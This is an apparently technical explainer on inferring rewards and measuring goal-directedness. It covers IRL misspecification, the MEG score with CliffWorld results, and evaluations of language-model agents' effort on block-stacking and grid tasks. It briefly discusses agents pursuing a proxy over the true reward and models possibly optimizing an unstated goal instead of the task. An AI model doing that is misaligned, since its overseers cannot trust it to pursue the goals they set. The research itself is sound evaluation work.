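That analysis treats an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much the two differ. Its distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the rewards after shaping is removed. This angle is similar to the one Karwowski and colleagues use.

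An arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. This holds for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy (MCE). For example, if an agent choosing between A and B picks A 50.1% of the time, we infer that it prefers A, but a drop to 49.9% reverses the inference. The risk is greatest when optimization pressure is low, because agents with very different rewards then all behave almost randomly.

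Any error in the discount factor, however small, can also lead to a distance of 0.5, or an angle of 60°. (The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart.) Suppose the vacuum robot has γ = 0.51 and mostly tips, while the observer assumes γ = 0.5. One reward that fits perfectly at γ = 0.5 includes shaping with Φ = 1,000 on the floor and 0 in the dock. At γ = 0.5, this shaping lowers the robot's return by 1,000 whether it docks or stays on the floor forever, so it has no effect on which behavior is best. At γ = 0.51, docking still lowers the return by 1,000, but staying lowers it by about 1,020. The difference of 20 exceeds the roughly 6 units the robot gets from dust, so docking at once is optimal under the inferred reward.

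The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and a sensible observer would pick a reward with less shaping. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the worst case, but the observer would then need to be sure that they had not excluded the true reward.

### How well the models describe people

The practical effect of these errors depends on how far real behavior is from the models. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Skalse and Abate also cite two long-standing findings about human choice that conflict with the usual assumptions.

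People often discount the future hyperbolically, so value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Exponential discounting, which MDPs use, rules out this reversal. Adding 30 days to both delays multiplies both values by the same factor, so a Boltzmann agent's choices become more even, but it still more often picks the option with the higher Q*. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models include only the average outcome.

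Both findings concern the values that go into softmax, and a model can apply softmax to hyperbolically discounted values instead. The red-bus/blue-bus problem is more serious for the Boltzmann model because the fault is in the softmax rule itself. An observer who ignores any of these patterns will treat it as randomness and may estimate too low a β.

Skalse and Abate also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models from behavioral psychology and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but found that a more accurate model reduces these errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, which do not guarantee that a small improvement in the model will help.

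### Scoring an agent against random guessing

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem of units by reporting how well a reward predicts an agent's behavior, instead of β. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

To calculate MEG for a given reward, one first finds the most random policy for each return that an agent could attain. In an MDP, these are the MCE policies for every β from −∞ to ∞. One then picks the policy that best predicts the agent's actions, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives them, and subtracts the same average for uniform guessing:

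MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σₜ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of actions, and the expectation follows the agent's actual behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. It moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, for an average of 0.6. A softmax policy moves toward the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is

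0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Uniform guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score the same. If β were fixed at 1, the score would change with the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 but −0.018 with utilities of ±2, although its behavior is identical. MEG is also zero for any reward that the agent's decisions cannot affect, such as a reward for the sun rising.

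In tasks with a fixed number of decisions, an agent's MEG score for a known reward depends only on its return. Under an MCE policy, the expected log-probability of the agent's actions is β times its return plus a term that does not depend on its behavior. The best-fitting policy has the same return as the agent, so the agent's score equals that policy's KL divergence from uniform. How the agent earned the return does not affect the score, so MEG cannot identify an agent that is consistently wrong. In the ten-action task, the agent that always takes the same good action scores 0.17 nats, the same as the softmax policy at the peak.

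### The algorithm and its tests

To calculate the score in an MDP, one starts with a guess for β, solves the soft Bellman equations, and compares the resulting policy's return with the agent's. One then raises β if the agent's return is higher and lowers it if the agent's return is lower. For an optimal agent, β grows without limit, but the score still converges. When the reward is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the parameters of a candidate reward, such as a small neural network, to predict the agent better. This search can stop at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

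The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for being in the top right. A cliff along the top row gives a reward of −10, and wind sometimes blows the agent upward. They scored optimal policies for goals of different sizes, and ε-greedy policies, which make some moves at random.

| Policy | Score for the known reward (nats) | Score for the best reward found (nats) |
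|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the known reward mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. The score for the best reward found stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its path well. With a goal of one square, the best reward found scored 34.3 and the known reward scored 37.8, so the search can miss a better one.

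The score for the known reward drops from 37.8 for an optimal agent to 2.4 for one that moves at random 10% of the time. The score depends only on return, and a few random moves near a cliff probably lower the return so much that a far more random policy could match it. An observer who saw only the 2.4 might conclude that the agent was barely optimizing, even though it made the best available move at least 90% of the time.

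MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. The observer must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, so a record of behavior is not enough. The calculation may be intractable for large tasks. The score depends on which variables the reward can refer to, and is misleadingly low if the agent pursues something the observer didn't think to measure. It also applies only to situations in which the observer saw the agent. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places.

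### Scoring one agent against two rewards

An observer can use MEG to compare how well the proxy and the true reward explain the same behavior, as the table shows for the ten-action softmax policy. The last column includes the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest for agents that do worse than random.

| β | Score toward proxy (nats) | Score toward true reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.805 | 0.17 | +0.01 |
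| 1.61 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.56 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 2.14 | −0.40 |

At β = 3, the agent earns less true reward than random choice would. The policy that best predicts its behavior from the true reward has a fitted β of −1.22, so the agent avoids good actions. If we ignored the minus sign, the agent would seem over ten times as directed toward the true reward at β = 3 as at the peak.

The gap between the two scores also shows how quickly an observer could tell which reward the agent is pursuing. At β = 3, each choice is on average 1.43 nats more likely under the best proxy explanation than under the best true-reward explanation, so five typical choices favor the proxy by more than 1,000 to 1. At the peak, the difference is only about 0.16 nats per choice, and reaching the same confidence takes more than 40 choices. However, the observer must have thought of both rewards beforehand, and a designer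 who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

### Tests on language-model agents

MEG is not very informative about a language model if the reward can depend on the text itself, because any deterministic policy then counts as maximally directed toward producing its own output. Researchers have instead put language models in small artificial worlds with a stated goal and measured how well they pursue it.

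Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their measure is

(actual return − random return) / (return at full capability − random return)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did not solve the task. The score resembles the share of available gain, except that its upper limit is what this agent can do, so an agent that has never discovered the exploit would not lose points for failing to use it.

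The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks. In the simplest one, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but it can learn the blocks' heights only through noisy measurements. The error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so for a 10 cm block, averaging nine measurements reduces the standard deviation from 1 cm to about 0.33 cm. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers first asked it to measure a single block, with no other task. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which an agent with the same measurement errors picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, and some added random disturbances and distracting text.

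They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but started building anyway and did not build the best tower.

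The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but did not close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. The length of the text did not cause the decline in measuring.

The method assumes that models use their full ability on the short subtasks. If they don't, the estimate of their ability is too low and their score is too high. A low score could also mean that a model is optimizing hard for a goal other than the stated task, such as keeping its answers short, which developers may have trained it to do. A single β would represent this as randomness, even though the models consistently stop after one measurement. Developers have released many stronger models since, so the ranking is out of date.

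Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with optimal play. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 to 15 squares wide and from fully open to maze-like. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to this share.

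The model also sometimes moved toward objects that only looked useful. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. These errors favor the key, so softmax noise around the stated goal describes them poorly.

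Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if its internal map of the grid were accurate. They trained a small network to reconstruct that map from the model's internal activity, and recalculated the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. On nearly open grids the figure was 88.4%, which is strong evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. In mazes it was 37.4%. Some of these matches must be luck, because on an open grid about half of all wrong moves would be right if the goal were placed at random. The real map also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did in almost every condition. Directly altering the internal activity at a single layer did not affect the model's choices, so the researchers could not show that the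 beliefs they reconstructed caused its behavior.

Neither study fits β, but the grid results allow a rough estimate. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. On a fairly open grid, a wrong move usually adds two steps, and an accuracy of 94.5% (the figure for the second most open grids) corresponds to a Boltzmann β of about 1.4. In a maze corridor, mistakes are more likely at the same β because there are more wrong moves available, and two of the three hit a wall and add only one step. An accuracy of 66.6% then corresponds to a β of about 1.5. So a large fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is optimizing less. But no single β fits all these grids, because at that β the model should also have made at least 5% of its moves wrongly on fully open grids, where it made no mistakes.

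Even the randomness of a language model's choices is hard to define. Once GPT-OSS-20B had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so a β based on those probabilities would be very large. Arghal and colleagues instead counted how often the model chose each move over repeated runs, which includes the variation in its reasoning. That variation depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. They set it to 0.7, and a different setting could have changed the measured randomness for the same model.
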